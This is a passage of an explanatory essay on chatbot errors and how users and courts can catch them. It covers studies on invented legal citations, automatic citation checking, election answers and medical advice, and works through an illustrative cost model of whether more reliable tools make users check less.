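People also noticed some errors without opening anything. Theta contradicted itself in three of its twelve explanations for wrong answers. For example, it answered that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave population figures that work out at about half. People agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers with a contradictory explanation, compared with 83.3% of those with a consistent one. Kim and colleagues suggest that developers could highlight such contradictions, which would give users a reason to doubt a particular answer.

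### Checking every citation automatically

A court could check every citation when someone files a document, even if nobody suspects an error. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson tested how well AI could do this. They collected 1,300 legal excerpts, mostly from federal appeal briefs written before AI was in wide use, and inserted five kinds of errors. Their best system was a version of GPT-5 that could search legal databases and the web.

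| Type of error | Share caught |
|---|---|
| The case doesn't exist | 100% |
| The citation leads to a different case | 97.1% |
| The case doesn't support the claim | 84.0% |
| The quotation is not exact | 82.6% |
| The page number is wrong | 18.2% |
| **All errors** | **82.8%** |

The system caught few wrong page numbers because free public databases often leave out the official page numbers. It also found more than ten citation mistakes that the original lawyers had made without AI.

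This technology could have caught the fake cases in *Mata* and the Alabama appeal before a judge read them. A database lookup can detect nonexistent cases without an AI model, but it will also flag real cases missing from the database. Suppose lawyers file 10,000 citations, of which 100 are invented, and the database is missing 2% of the real ones. The court would receive 100 correct alerts and 198 false ones. A clerk should therefore check each alert before the court rejects anything.

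Better access to the law would reduce these false alarms and help people check citations themselves. Many American rulings are available only in expensive commercial databases. In Canada, a free database called CanLII covers most court opinions, so Liu and colleagues think courts there can reasonably expect even people without a lawyer to check that a case exists. Better access isn't enough on its own, since Canadian courts still issued more than a hundred decisions about AI hallucinations in just over two years.

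Liu and colleagues also want developers to build citation checks into free chatbots, because newer models don't always invent fewer citations. In their other experiment, they gave eight generations of free ChatGPT models about 100 legal drafting tasks and checked more than 8,000 of the resulting citations. Early versions of GPT-4o invented far fewer than GPT-3.5, but GPT-5.1, since replaced by newer models, invented 6.57% of its citations, significantly more than some earlier models. If each citation carried that risk independently, a brief with 20 citations would have a 74% chance of containing at least one fake.

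### What is left for the user

No developer has removed every error. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), by the disinformation research organisation ISD, reports that 29% of chatbots' answers to general questions about the US midterms were incomplete, inaccurate or outdated. GPT-5.5 did best, with 89% of its answers accurate, specific and complete, compared with 61% for Meta's Muse Spark, which twice gave the wrong date for Election Day. A voter who knows that chatbots make such mistakes can check the date on an official website without waiting for Meta to fix its model.

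Some fixes take years, as the dates of the Florida rule and the EU's high-risk duties show. Others don't last, as the increase in GPT-5.1's invented citations shows. Education can protect people in the meantime if it changes what they do.

Users also know better than a developer what they need an answer for. Someone who asks when a treaty was signed may need the date for a pub quiz or for a legal claim with a strict deadline. The chatbot's answer would be equally reliable in both cases, but only the legal claim would justify a careful check. A developer could make the chatbot ask about the stakes or add more checks for legal questions, but the chatbot would sometimes misjudge how much checking an answer needs.

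An experiment on medical advice provides the strongest evidence that a good model isn't enough. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, studied 1,298 people who had to work out what was wrong in ten medical scenarios and what to do next, such as go to hospital or stay at home. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they normally would. The results, as Blanchard and colleagues report them, were much better for the models than for the people using them:

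| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right next step |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People with a model did no better than the control group. The largest gap was in identifying the condition, which the models could nearly always do from the full description. Andrew Bean told NPR that people "don't know what they are supposed to be telling the model". Riddle (2026), in *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*, describes two participants who worded the same scenario slightly differently. One mentioned "the worst headache I've ever had" and was told to go to the emergency room. The other left it out and was told to take aspirin and stay home, although the condition was life-threatening.

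Here the user contributes to the error before there is an answer to check, unlike when she accepts an invented citation. A general warning would not tell her what she had left out. A lesson could teach people to describe how severe a symptom is, when it started and what else they have noticed, but a developer could also have the chatbot ask about these things, as doctors do. The questions would come when people needed them and would help those who had never had the lesson. Bean and colleagues tested neither approach. OpenAI told NPR that the study used an older model and that the company had since addressed some of the concerns, so the gap may now be smaller.

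Better models would still help with the second task, since even the models alone chose the right next step only 56.3% of the time. In another study that Riddle describes, chatbots treated 52% of emergencies as less serious than they were. ChatGPT recognised textbook emergencies but struggled to judge how long a patient with a more complicated problem could wait.

Doctors who spoke to NPR, however, didn't want patients to stop using chatbots. Robert Wachter, of the University of California, San Francisco, considers the chatbots' advice "substantially better than nothing" for people who can't easily see a doctor. Adam Rodman, of Harvard Medical School, advises against using them to decide whether something is an emergency, a task they handle poorly, but recommends the safer use of preparing for an appointment.

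### Whether a better tool makes users careless

According to the model in *Counting the Bandages*, people may check a more reliable tool so much less that just as many errors get through. Part of this argument is plausible, since it makes sense to check a tool less when it makes fewer mistakes. Blanchard and colleagues cite a survey of office workers in which those with more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in their own ability reported more. The survey can't show whether the confidence or the thinking habits came first.

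Whether users end up worse off depends on how careful they were before the improvement, because

missed errors = answers × error rate × share of errors that the user misses

Suppose checking an answer takes $2 worth of a user's time and finds 90% of errors, and each missed error costs her $100. A new version of her chatbot then cuts the share of wrong answers from 10% to 4%. The table uses these invented figures to compare an occasional checker, who used to check half the answers, with a careful user, who used to check them all.

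| | Answers | Wrong | Checked | Missed errors | Loss from errors | Cost of checks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occasional checker, old version | 1,000 | 10% | 50% | 55 | $5,500 | $1,000 | $6,500 |
| She checks half as often | 1,000 | 4% | 25% | 31 | $3,100 | $500 | $3,600 |
| She stops checking | 1,000 | 4% | 0% | 40 | $4,000 | $0 | $4,000 |
| She stops checking and asks twice as much | 2,000 | 4% | 0% | 80 | $8,000 | $0 | $8,000 |
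| Careful user, old version | 1,000 | 10% | 100% | 10 | $1,000 | $2,000 | $3,000 |
| She keeps checking everything | 1,000 | 4% | 100% | 4 | $400 | $2,000 | $2,400 |
| She stops checking | 1,000 | 4% | 0% | 40 | $4,000 | $0 | $4,000 |

The occasional checker is better off with the new version even if she never checks again. For every 100 errors the old version made, the new one makes 40, and she was already missing 55 of the 100. The careful user was missing only 10, so if she stops checking, she misses four times as many errors as before and her total cost rises by a third.

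The argument is therefore weakest for ordinary users. In F-Secure's survey, only about 30% of chatbot users said they regularly checked answers, so most of the rest had little checking to give up. The argument is stronger for editors, pharmacists and court clerks, whose job is to catch nearly every error.

The careful user stopped checking too soon. With the new version, a check saves her an average of $3.60 (4% × $100 × 0.9) and costs $2, so she should keep checking. If the error rate fell to 2%, a check would save only $1.80 and she could reasonably stop. She would then miss 20 errors instead of 10, but her total cost would fall from $3,000 to $2,000.

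That decision could still be bad for everyone else. Suppose each missed error also costs other people $200, as when an opponent and a judge have to deal with an invented citation. The total cost would rise from $5,000 (10 errors at $300 each, plus $2,000 for checks) to $6,000 (20 errors at $300 each). A better tool can therefore do more harm overall when the person who decides whether to check doesn't bear most of the loss.

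Heavier use can also outweigh an improvement. The occasional checker who asks twice as many questions loses $8,000 in total, more than she did with the old version. Counting only the extra errors would be misleading, because the loss per answer has fallen from $6.50 to $4 and she has 1,000 more answers, most of them useful. The outcome would be worse if she also started trusting the chatbot with more important questions, since each error would then cost more.

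The remaining errors may also be harder to find. Liu and colleagues note that newer models cite more cases per document and draw on less familiar ones, which can take longer to verify. If checks found only 45% of errors instead of 90%, the occasional checker would miss 31 errors even if she still checked half of the new version's answers. She would miss the same number if checks still found 90% of errors but she checked half as many answers.

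Automatic checks can make users careless too, but the checks themselves don't become less reliable through boredom when errors are rare. Suppose a lawyer's drafts misdescribe ten cases and she normally catches five. If she stopped checking and relied on a program that caught 84% of such errors, as the best system did in Liu's test, an average of 1.6 would get through. If she kept checking and still caught half of the errors the program missed, the average would be 0.8.
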